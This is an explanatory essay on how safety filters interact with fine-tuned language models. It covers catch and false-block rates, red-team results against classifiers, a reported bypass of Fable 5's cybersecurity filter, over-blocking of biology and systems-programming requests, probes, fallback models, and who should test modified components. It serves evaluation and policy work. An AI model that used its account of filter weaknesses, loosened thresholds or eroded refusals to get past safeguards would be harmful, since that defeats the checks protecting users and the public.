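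Sharma and colleagues' measurements show that the factors can be very unequal. They paid outsiders to try to extract answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a filtered version of Claude, Anthropic's model. They then tested a random tenth of those prompts on several configurations. A version of Claude with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the ordinary version to about 14%. Adding an input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training removed only about an eighth of the harmful answers, while the input filter removed six-sevenths of the rest. The outsiders were working hard to get past the safeguards, so refusal training would probably account for a larger share of the reduction on cruder requests.

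### Moving the threshold

In this invented example, a filter screens 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The modifier then raises the filter's threshold, as the medical-software firm did for its doctors.

| | Strict filter | Loosened filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests that pass | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless requests blocked (number) | 9,990 | 1,998 |
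| Share of all blocks that are correct | 8.7% | 29.8% |

Harmful requests are so rare here that most blocked requests are harmless under either setting, even though the strict filter allows 99% of harmless requests. Loosening it lets through about 80 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for something easy to find elsewhere, and terrible if they concern weapons.

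The table covers only the filter. If the model refuses 90% of the harmful requests that reach it, loosening the filter raises the number of harmful answers from 5 to 15. If the modifier has also fine-tuned the model and its refusal rate has fallen to 60%, there would be 20 harmful answers with the strict filter and 60 with the loosened one. The filter change alone triples the number and the fine-tuning alone quadruples it, but together they multiply it by 12.

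Even this calculation assumes that r stays the same when the threshold moves, and it may not. The filter used to block the 100 additional requests as suspicious, so they may be more blatant than the 50 that were already getting through. If the fine-tuned model refuses 60% of the original 50 and 95% of the new 100, it gives 25 harmful answers instead of 60. The modifier has to measure r again after moving the threshold, because the old figure was measured on a different set of requests.

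Developers commonly choose a threshold by limiting false blocks and then catching as much as they can within the limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within limits on false blocks. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false blocks on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful. A threshold set this way suits the traffic used to set it. Doctors ask about opioids far more often than WildChat's users do, so the same threshold would probably block a larger share of their questions.

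### False blocks in Anthropic's filters

The first prototype filter that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, which made it useless as a product. They then added many more descriptions of permitted content to the filter's training rules, reset the thresholds and built the filter from a smaller model. The improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

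Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. Red-teamers (people paid to attack a system) tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
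| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This saves a great deal of computation, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The vulnerability rates for the last three systems are based on two, five and one successful attacks, too few to rank those systems with confidence.

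Low averages like these do not apply to every product. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strict filters, and to a small group of trusted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure cannot be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects.

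Repairing a filter can also make it block harmless requests in tasks that have little to do with the repair. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Rewriting the policy

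A modifier can change a filter's behaviour by editing its written policy, without touching the threshold. Some filters are general language models that read the policy along with each text. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in 2025, the user writes the policy and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can easily set up and customise filters based on prompted language models. But adding one sentence to the policy can change both the catch rate and the false-block rate, and there is no training run to prompt a new test.

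Anthropic's classifiers need retraining when the policy changes, because developers use the policy to generate the training examples. A policy change can also greatly affect how often the classifiers block harmless requests. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to rules covering biological, radiological and nuclear as well as chemical weapons, the false-block rate was about 1.74%, well above the increase of 0.38 percentage points with the chemical rules alone.

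Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then rewrote the rules to permit specific harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no catch rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter now misses more.

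By November 2026, Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

### Who gets blocked

False blocks fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles the activity the filter is meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues found that false blocks increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

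An anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safety filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with looser filters, answered all 120. The test is small, and Anthropic has since loosened the biology filter, but the pattern fits the company's account of the launch. A journalist at Understanding AI triggered the filter by asking "What is protein?" but got a normal answer when they asked again soon afterwards.

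Programmers had similar trouble. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that the filter particularly affected low-level work in C, C++ and Rust, and that words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could trigger it. Rust programmers cannot easily avoid "unsafe", because it is a keyword in the language.

Not all of these blocks are mistakes, because the filter is designed to block some legitimate work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, is in the second most dangerous group, and Fable 5's filter is meant to block it. Anthropic accepts that this is everyday work for security professionals. Whether a test is legitimate or criminal depends on who does it and with what permission, and the text of a request rarely proves either. A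 security firm would count the block as false and Anthropic would count it as correct, so they could report different false-block rates for the same filter.

Language and dialect can cause the same unevenness. A filter trained on few examples of a dialect may score its ordinary expressions too high or its harmful ones too low. Sharma and colleagues translated training examples into other languages to vary the data, which should help, but an average error rate can still hide a large gap between languages. In another invented example, 95% of requests are in English, and the filter falsely blocks 0.1% of them. The other 5% are in a second language, and it falsely blocks 2.1% of those. The overall rate is 0.2%, the same as for the loosened filter above, but the filter falsely blocks requests in the second language 21 times as often as requests in English.

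A low false-block rate means little without the catch rate beside it. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models as screeners of biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless, and recorded how often each refused to engage:

| Model | Refused, toxin | Refused, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

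Haiku had a perfect record on harmless sequences because it engaged with every sequence. Sonnet and Opus refused toxins at similar rates, but Sonnet refused harmless sequences nearly six times as often as Opus. The measured share of toxins detected differed about tenfold depending on whether evaluators counted refusals as detections or excluded them.

### Cost, delay and interrupted work

A filter is usually another model that runs alongside the main one. The Frontier Model Forum ranks the common types roughly by expense. General language models with a written policy tend to cost the most and add the most delay, classifiers trained for the purpose cost less, and probes cost the least. Anthropic moved to less expensive types between 2025 and 2026. *Exstill* reports that the newer filters add roughly 1% to computing cost on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

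Making screening faster or less computationally demanding can weaken it. According to *Exstill*, reasoning about a written policy takes so much time and computing power that OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, relies on smaller classifiers to select what it assesses. Safety Reasoner is more accurate than these classifiers, but it never assesses content they fail to select. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously so that the user need not wait for the result, but a harmful answer may then reach the user before the check has finished.

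Agents, systems that carry out a long task through many model calls, are more exposed to false blocks than chatbots. If a filter wrongly blocks each call with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests and errors are independent, a task of 200 requests has a 9.5% chance of being interrupted at least once. At 0.2%, the loosened setting in the earlier example, the chance is 33%. Real errors cluster by subject, so most tasks would run without interruption, while a task full of security code might stop repeatedly. A modifier who builds an agent therefore needs to know how often whole tasks are interrupted in its own field, and it cannot reliably calculate this from a per-request rate.

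When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the system may "fall back" to a less capable Claude model, which answers instead. Anthropic runs these checks on every user request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. *False Positives* describes a case in which the system would not scan source code for unused lines without first switching to the older model. A long task can therefore contain work by two models of different ability, and a tester who records only whether the task finished will miss the change.

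### When a filter hides the model behind it

A good filter makes a weak model hard to notice when the whole system is tested. Guo and colleagues' adapter, trained on 5,000 everyday instructions, raised Llama-3.1's harmful-answer rate from 6.2% to 44.8%. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests, and the model's rates are the same for the requests that pass, the adapter raises the system's harmful-answer rate from 0.06% to 0.45%. A system test with 500 harmful requests would then produce about two harmful answers from the fine-tuned version, and about one such test in nine would produce none. Testing the fine-tuned model without the filter would produce about 224.

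The hidden weakness matters when the filter fails or someone loosens it. At a catch rate of 85%, the same system would give about 34 harmful answers in 500. Filters can also fail for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Sharma and colleagues at first thought that one red-teamer had defeated their system completely, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer. Some customers get a model with fewer filters by design, as Mythos 5's users did, so they depend more on the model's own refusals.

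Cunningham and colleagues compared two filter designs that guarded different Claude models. They justified this by arguing that the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the robustness of the filter. That is reasonable for comparing filters, but it also means that a good result for the whole system is weak evidence about the model inside it.

Filters can obscure a model's abilities as well as its refusals. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 four points above Opus 4.8 on its index of general ability. Artificial Analysis ran that test with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. The score fairly describes what customers could buy, but it may understate the underlying model's ability in subjects where the filter often triggers.

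Understanding AI reports that Anthropic originally planned to secretly degrade Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing rival language models. Researchers objected that nobody could benchmark such a model properly, and Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within days. In an explanation quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it and it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false blocks. The company concluded that choosing the invisible safeguard had been wrong. It would have been especially damaging for evaluation because testers could have mistaken the degraded answers for the model's best work.

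### When the model changes and the filter stays the same

An output filter learns from examples of what a model writes. Sharma and colleagues generated their examples with a Claude model that had no refusal training, then varied them by paraphrase, translation and other means. A fine-tuned model may write quite differently from these examples. After training on clinical notes, the medical assistant might answer a question about a pain patch with "↑ 75 q72h", meaning an increase to 75 micrograms an hour with a new patch every 72 hours. A filter trained on few examples of such shorthand could miss a dangerous dose, or block a correct one because the shorthand resembles code.

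An exchange classifier should handle short answers better, since its input also includes the question. Cunningham and colleagues adopted the design because some answers make sense only alongside the request. But including the request does not give a filter the meaning of hospital abbreviations, and the modifier would still need to test the filter on answers from the new model.

Probes depend on the model more directly. A separate classifier reads text, so two models that write the same sentence get the same score. A probe reads activations, and fine-tuning can change those even when the sentence stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version, though this is often quick. In Anthropic's system the probe has two jobs. It selects the exchanges that get a second look, and for those exchanges it also contributes to the final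 score:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If fine-tuning lowers the probe's scores on harmful exchanges, some of those exchanges will never reach the second classifier, however accurate it is. A developer who changed only the model's weights would then have weakened the filter too.

A probe is still useful partly because it makes different mistakes from a text classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to score it, which slightly inflates the results, but weighting the probe and classifier equally worked almost as well.

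### Cascading effects

Neumann and Singh have a general name for such interactions. A cascade, in their sense, is the process by which components of a system affect one another through their inputs and outputs, so that their effects can amplify, dampen or cancel each other. They sort what components do into five kinds of change:

- adding information or abilities, as retrieval software and tools do
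- altering how the model behaves, as fine-tuning and system prompts do
- bringing in details about the user, such as conversation history
- removing or suppressing material, as safety filters do
- rearranging the presentation of an answer

Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between such systems and a blended soup. If the soup tastes wrong, the cook may be unable to pick out the ingredient responsible, and the fault may lie in the combination. They also point out that the path through a system can change while it runs, because one component's output determines which component acts next. In Fable 5's fallback, for example, the filter's score determines which model writes the answer.

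The paper is conceptual, with no experiments and a hypothetical chatbot as its main example. The formula for two safeguards suggests a way to test its argument. If the parts were separable, changing the model would not affect the filter's catch rate c, and changing the filter would not affect the model's refusal rate r. Either rate could change, however, because moving a threshold changes which requests reach the model, and fine-tuning can change what a probe reads. These mechanisms make the argument plausible for filters, but they do not show how large the effects are in practice. In some systems a text filter and a lightly tuned model may be nearly independent, and separate tests would then predict the combined result quite well.

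The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing components separately can also catch a weakness earlier. Neumann and Singh want audits to examine components both individually and in combination. The research they call for includes evaluating how a system changes as its configuration varies. Such experiments could show how often separate tests are wrong, and by how much.

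## Is the modifier well placed to evaluate the change?

Someone has to test a modified model and its filter together, and the modifier is the obvious candidate because it made the change, usually still has the original, and often knows who will use the result. But it also has to be willing to spend time and money on testing, and other people need a reason to believe its results. Most arguments for relying on the modifier concern its ability to test, and some are much stronger than others.

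### Knowledge of the change

The medical-software firm knows that it trained an adapter, which clinical notes it used, and that it raised the filter threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who received only the finished assistant would have to infer all this from its answers. The firm can therefore test more efficiently, by concentrating on requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8 and on drugs that appear often in the notes.

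Often nobody else has this information. Of the roughly 1,300 model cards checked in Han and Takahashi's audit, only 362 documented the training dataset.

A modifier can have a dataset without having looked at it, though. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. One described a job that the client called "object tracking". She watched the client's videos and realised the system would monitor garment workers, who were there from six in the morning until nine at night. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on her team who inspected the data.

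The modifier also knows little about what happened before it received the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers each year on how much they disclose, gives one indication of how little the modifier can find out. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. Training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

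The assumptions behind the original safety tests can matter as much as the data. Suppose the upstream developer tested its model only with the filter on, because it expected everyone to use both. The medical-software firm could then loosen the filter and still rely on results obtained with the strict filter. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) warn in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that different developers may have tested their components against different threats.

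### Access to both versions

A modifier can estimate the effect of its change without knowing how the original model was trained, by putting the same questions to the original and modified versions. Suppose the upstream developer reports that its model answers 2% of harmful requests, and a medical-software firm measures 9% for its fine-tuned version. The firm cannot tell whether fine-tuning caused the difference, because the two tests used different requests and different judges. If the firm runs its own test on the original and gets 8%, fine-tuning probably added about one percentage point.

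This is probably the best argument for the modifier, but it depends on access. A firm that downloaded the weights can keep the original indefinitely, but one that rents a model may lose it, because providers update their models regularly and reserve the right to change or withdraw services at will, according to Cobbe and colleagues. A customer may also be unable to switch off the host's filter, which would prevent it from measuring the model's own refusals. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, but had too little information about the process and too little control over it to compare the results directly with those from open models.

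Even with full access, the modifier learns only about the questions it asks, and a comparison of refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

### Control of the final configuration

The modifier may be the only party that can test the system exactly as it will run. This is often true of filter changes, because the modifier sets the filter's threshold and knows which model the filter is used with.

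Fine-tuning through an interface is different because the host controls the finished system. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which proposes a way to preserve refusals during such training, places responsibility for safety on the host. The paper assumes this and does not establish who does the testing, but the assumption is consistent with the host's control, since the host can change its filters the day after the customer finishes testing.

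The configuration can also change after it leaves the modifier. The hospital group that buys the medical assistant might connect it to patient records or rewrite the system prompt. The modifier's test covers the system only as it was at handover. After that, the deployer can observe the system better than the modifier can, even if the deployer has less technical skill.

### Knowledge of the users and the field

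Williams and colleagues point out that upstream developers are unlikely to have the sector knowledge to adapt their models to every use. Testing the adapted models requires much of the same knowledge. A general safety test will not include a particular hospital's abbreviations or the questions its doctors ask on night shifts.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has shown what an application builder can measure. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe a framework that they developed there and tried on two chatbots intended for users outside the agency. They began by deciding which failures mattered to a government body and settled on three groups:

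- undesirable content, such as hateful language
- specialised advice, such as medical, legal or financial guidance from an unqualified source
- political content, because the public service is supposed to be apolitical

An upstream developer would have little reason to treat a mild political opinion as a safety failure. Local requirements can also be stricter than general ones. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to decline any conversation about self-harm. A standard safety classifier would pass a kind and sensible answer, but the owner would count that answer as a failure.

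Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones. They tested each chatbot as a black box, sending prompts to the complete application and examining only its responses. The safety score was the share of responses that were safe. Language models worked best as judges of whether a chatbot had refused, and the team advises checking any such judge against human labels.

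By their account, the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them before release, and made the people responsible for the chatbots more confident. Their account of the pilot omits the chatbots' scores, so it is hard to judge how much the tests found. The added confidence is also weak evidence that the chatbots were safer.

Goh and colleagues describe the method as a rough assessment of simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user. They set no general pass mark and warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. A poor score may be tolerable if, for example, users have to log in. The framework measures the application as it stands, so a modifier would also have to run the same prompts on the original to measure the effect of the change.

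Knowledge of the field can also mislead a modifier about which risks to test for. Goh and colleagues suggest that a maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful content and a great deal about incorrect technical answers. Those priorities are reasonable, but if the company fine-tunes a model on parts manuals, the model may become more willing to help with malware or fraud, which nobody at the company thought relevant. The modifier's knowledge of its field is a good reason to add tests, but it doesn't justify dropping the general ones.

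Some modifiers do not know the field. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees was a student building software to detect cancer in X-ray images. He did not know how the images were made or what an X-ray machine looked like, so he could not judge the limitations of his dataset. In a case like this, the radiologists who use the software would know more about how it is likely to fail than the person who trained it.

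### What upstream developers can foresee

Williams and colleagues argue that upstream developers are unlikely to predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification. The number of derivative models on public hubs supports this argument.

This shows that the upstream developer's tests are insufficient, but the modifier's tests may be insufficient too. Although the upstream developer cannot anticipate every dataset, it can fine-tune its own model on a few ordinary ones, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2, and publish how many harmful requests the model still refuses. A modifier would then know how robust its starting model was.

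The argument applies equally to a modifier whose model someone else fine-tunes again.

### Severe hazards

Modifiers are least able to evaluate a change where mistakes could be most serious. Williams and colleagues note that a legitimate improvement in a model's abilities can also make it more useful for causing harm. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on virology papers to help vaccine researchers. Its scientists can judge whether the answers about vaccines have improved. Judging whether the model would also help someone make a biological weapon requires knowing which steps most attackers fail at and whether the model's answers would help them succeed. Few vaccine companies employ people who know this.

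The medical-software firm trained its model on clinical notes that contain nothing about weapons, but the training may still have made the model more willing to discuss pathogens. The firm may have nobody who could assess the answers. It could count how often the model refuses requests from a public list of dangerous ones, but it probably could not tell whether an answer the model did give was useless or alarming.

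A leading upstream developer is more likely to have the necessary specialists, or the money to hire them. But it doesn't have the modified model unless it hosts that model or the modifier shares it.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, but may know nothing about anyone further away. The medical-software firm knows the publisher of its model and the hospital group that buys its assistant, but it may not know who labelled the publisher's training data, or that the hospital group has passed the assistant on to a chain of clinics.

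The horizon matters because assessing risk requires knowing both how the technology was built and tested, which the upstream developer knows best, and what people will use it for, which the deployer knows best. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no participant has enough knowledge of both, or enough control over both, to assess the risks reliably. They say that regulation based on risk management is arguably inappropriate for such systems.

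That conclusion is probably too strong for modified components. Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about AI rented as a service, where the customer never has a copy of the model. A modifier with downloaded weights can measure a change in refusals without knowing how the original developer achieved them. The horizon still affects which questions the modifier thinks to ask and how to interpret the results, because a rise from 1% to 3% in harmful answers may be trivial in one deployment and unacceptable in another.

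Later writers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and debated its consequences. A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, agrees that rules aimed at a single party will probably be insufficient and unfair. But the reviewer notes that courts and legislators have dealt with shared responsibility before, for example through product liability and joint-and-several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties. Courts can use these rules to decide who pays without tracing the exact cause of the harm. The rules may give a modifier a reason to test its changes, but they don't specify what it should test.

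*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about a risk that originated upstream. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when the business starts using them. Better disclosure would solve the first problem, but only testing the assembled system can reveal an interaction that no supplier knew about. The paper proposes keeping the business primarily responsible while giving suppliers a share that reflects their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

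Nobody knows how often the horizon prevents a useful evaluation. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about the actual relationships between organisations in these chains.

### What downstream developers do in practice

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 more. They also classified 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. The developers included both modifiers, who fine-tuned models, and people who used models unchanged.

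Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their models for safety, but the quality of the tests varied widely. Some combined automated scores with human review, while one picked a few questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe. Only five described studying the available information about a model's ethics and robustness, and only three described examining what was in the datasets to understand the risks. Eight relied to some extent on the companies behind the models having followed good safety practice.

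The survey asked how often developers took various precautions, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical priority). Testing for problems with the model's behaviour averaged 3.22, while testing for misuse averaged 2.94. Documentation averaged 2.93, and collecting users' feedback about safety had the lowest average, 2.86. About one respondent in eight never collected such feedback.

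The incident reports give a rough check on these priorities. One incident can count under several headings.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 18) | Survey importance (1 to 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unintended use or over-reliance | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
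| Contents of the fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |

Developers ranked unintended use and over-reliance lowest, although these contributed to almost a third of the incidents. But the importance scores differ only slightly, and the figure for fine-tuning data may be low only because the public can rarely trace a failure to a dataset.

Survey respondents agreed most strongly that poor documentation and a shortage of people were obstacles, with both scoring 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee said his company had no specialist in AI safety. 85% of respondents agreed that the lack of suitable evaluations and benchmarks was a problem, and 74% agreed that money and time were. Another interviewee said the public benchmarks for a task often did not match the fields that mattered to the project. These answers suggest that many developers would find it hard to run a good evaluation even if someone required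 it.

The study probably makes developers look somewhat better than they are. They reported their own behaviour, and those who agree to a long interview are likely to be more conscientious than average. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, then added five from their own professional network. The survey respondents came from a paid online panel, and about half had built no more than five AI-based projects. The incidents did not necessarily involve the developers in the study, so the comparison cannot show that their testing failed.

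### Dislocated accountability

A modifier may recognize a possible harm and still leave it to someone else to address. Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability. Their interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always thought that someone else in the supply chain should deal with it.

They trace much of this to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that people working on one can ignore the details of the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat anything outside their own part as somebody else's concern. An engineer who assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing components said he did not take full responsibility for the framework underneath, and that the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. Further down the chain, the technical lead of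 a virtual-reality company with defence customers was glad that programme managers kept him away from those customers.

Ordinary management reinforces the habit. One engineer said he did not work on responsible AI because nobody had allocated him any time for it. Some teams had contractors do the safety paperwork, including the model card that is supposed to inform the next developer. Another interviewee worried that raising ethical questions with every customer would drive customers away.

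More information would help a modifier that cannot see a risk, which is the problem the accountability horizon describes. Dislocated accountability needs a different remedy, because the modifier already sees the risk but thinks the hospital should deal with it.

Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common the attitude is, and Widder and Nafus also found exceptions. The developers of a body-scanning product tried it on one another and talked openly about how it made them feel. One company cancelled a contract after reports that a customer was using its software unethically. Later papers describe the same pattern more broadly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each organisation can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the obstacles to accountability into nine categories and 20 themes, and treats each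 category as a condition that makes accountability impossible. This view is bleaker than Widder and Nafus's evidence warrants, since their exceptions suggest that reputation, colleagues and contact with users can all make developers take responsibility.

### Whether others can trust the result

A modifier that has tested its work carefully may still not publish the results. Of the 2,688 small-model derivatives that Han and Takahashi collected, they could identify only 147 whose cards documented any safety aim or measure. For derivatives of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 324 of 3,353. These counts overstate how many cards documented efforts to make a model safer, because a card could qualify by stating that its author had removed the model's refusals.

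Commercial products do not look much better. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, nearly all built on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. For only four did they find safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank because they found no public information. They also invited the companies to correct the record, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. A company with blank entries may still have tested its agent, but its customers cannot tell whether it did.

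Modifiers have a financial reason to report selectively. The medical-software firm wants to sell its assistant, and a bad result could delay the sale. The firm can mislead readers without reporting a false number, by running several tests and publishing only the best result. If the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and the firm runs five tests with 200 new requests each, the lowest of the five results will average about 3.3%.

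Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar danger in a draft of the EU's AI Act. They feared that it would make some companies responsible for how a model had been trained and tested, which those companies could not check. With little supervision, these companies might be tempted to pretend that they could vouch for the training and testing. Developers can also use paperwork defensively. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

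The modifier has more incentive to measure some kinds of results accurately than others. Doctors complain when a filter blocks their questions, so the firm has a strong reason to measure false blocks accurately. But if the loosened filter helps someone misuse a drug, the victim may not be a customer and may never learn which system was involved. A modifier's figures on false blocks therefore deserve more trust than its figures on harmful answers, even if the same people produced both.

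The other candidates have interests of their own. An upstream developer benefits when people adopt its models, a deployer may already have paid for the system, and an outside evaluator may hope that the modifier will hire it again. Even an independent outside evaluator may lack access to the model behind the filter.

### Who can answer which question

The table assumes four separate organisations. A company that fills two of the roles can combine what it knows in each.

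| Question | Modifier | Upstream developer | Deployer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the modifier change, and with which data? | Yes | Only if it hosts the training or the modifier tells it | Only if the modifier tells it | Only if the modifier tells it |
| What did the original safety tests assume? | Only from documentation | Yes | Only from documentation | Only if the upstream developer shares the details |
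| Did the change weaken the model's refusals? | Yes, if it can run both versions without the filter | Yes, if it has the modified version | Rarely, since it usually sees only the finished system | Yes, with access to both versions |
| Does the model now give useful help with severe hazards? | Rarely, for lack of specialists | Often best placed, if it has the modified version | Very unlikely | Yes, with specialists and access |
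| How do the model and filter behave together? | Yes, up to handover | Only if it hosts them or receives a copy | Yes, from the outside, in the final configuration | Yes, with access to the final configuration |
| Does the filter block legitimate work? | Yes, with realistic requests | Only for general traffic | Best placed, from its users' experience | Yes, with help from the deployer |
| Has the system changed since the last test? | Knows its own changes | Knows its changes to the original and to anything it hosts | Knows its own changes, but may miss those of its suppliers | Only if someone tells it or it tests again |
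| Does it have a stake in a favourable result? | Yes, through sales or reputation | Often, through adoption of its model | Often, once it has bought the system | Less directly, unless it depends on the modifier for work |

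## How is a modified component tested?

No single test can show that a modification is safe. The modifier has to test both the part it changed and the assembled system, and compare the results with the original's. For the medical-software firm, which changed both the model and the filter threshold, the work has eight steps:

1. Record the change. The firm keeps the original weights, the adapter, the training data and settings, both thresholds and the system prompt.
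2. List the earlier results that the change could affect. The adapter puts every test of the model's answers in doubt. The new threshold affects only tests that someone ran with the filter on.
3. Test each changed component. The firm tests the adapted model without a filter, and the filter on a labelled list of harmful and harmless requests.
4. Test the assembled system, with the prompt, documents and tools that the doctors will use.
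5. Compare with the original by running the same tests on the publisher's model and filter.
6. Decide whether to release the change, repair it or drop it, using limits set before the results came in.
7. Document the tests for the hospital group, including the ones that went badly.
8. Monitor the system in use, and return to step 2 whenever something changes.

Recording comes first because a firm that has overwritten its old settings can't rebuild the system it wants to compare with. The list in step 2 limits how much testing the firm has to do. For example, if the firm had changed only the threshold, it could keep the publisher's results for the unfiltered model.

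### Testing the parts and the whole

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how the association's members test each safeguard separately to locate weaknesses more precisely. For a filter, they might measure recall (the share of harmful content it catches) and precision (the share of its blocks that are correct). For a model, they might measure how reliably it still refuses when a request is reworded. They also test the safeguards together, because ones that work individually can fail when combined.

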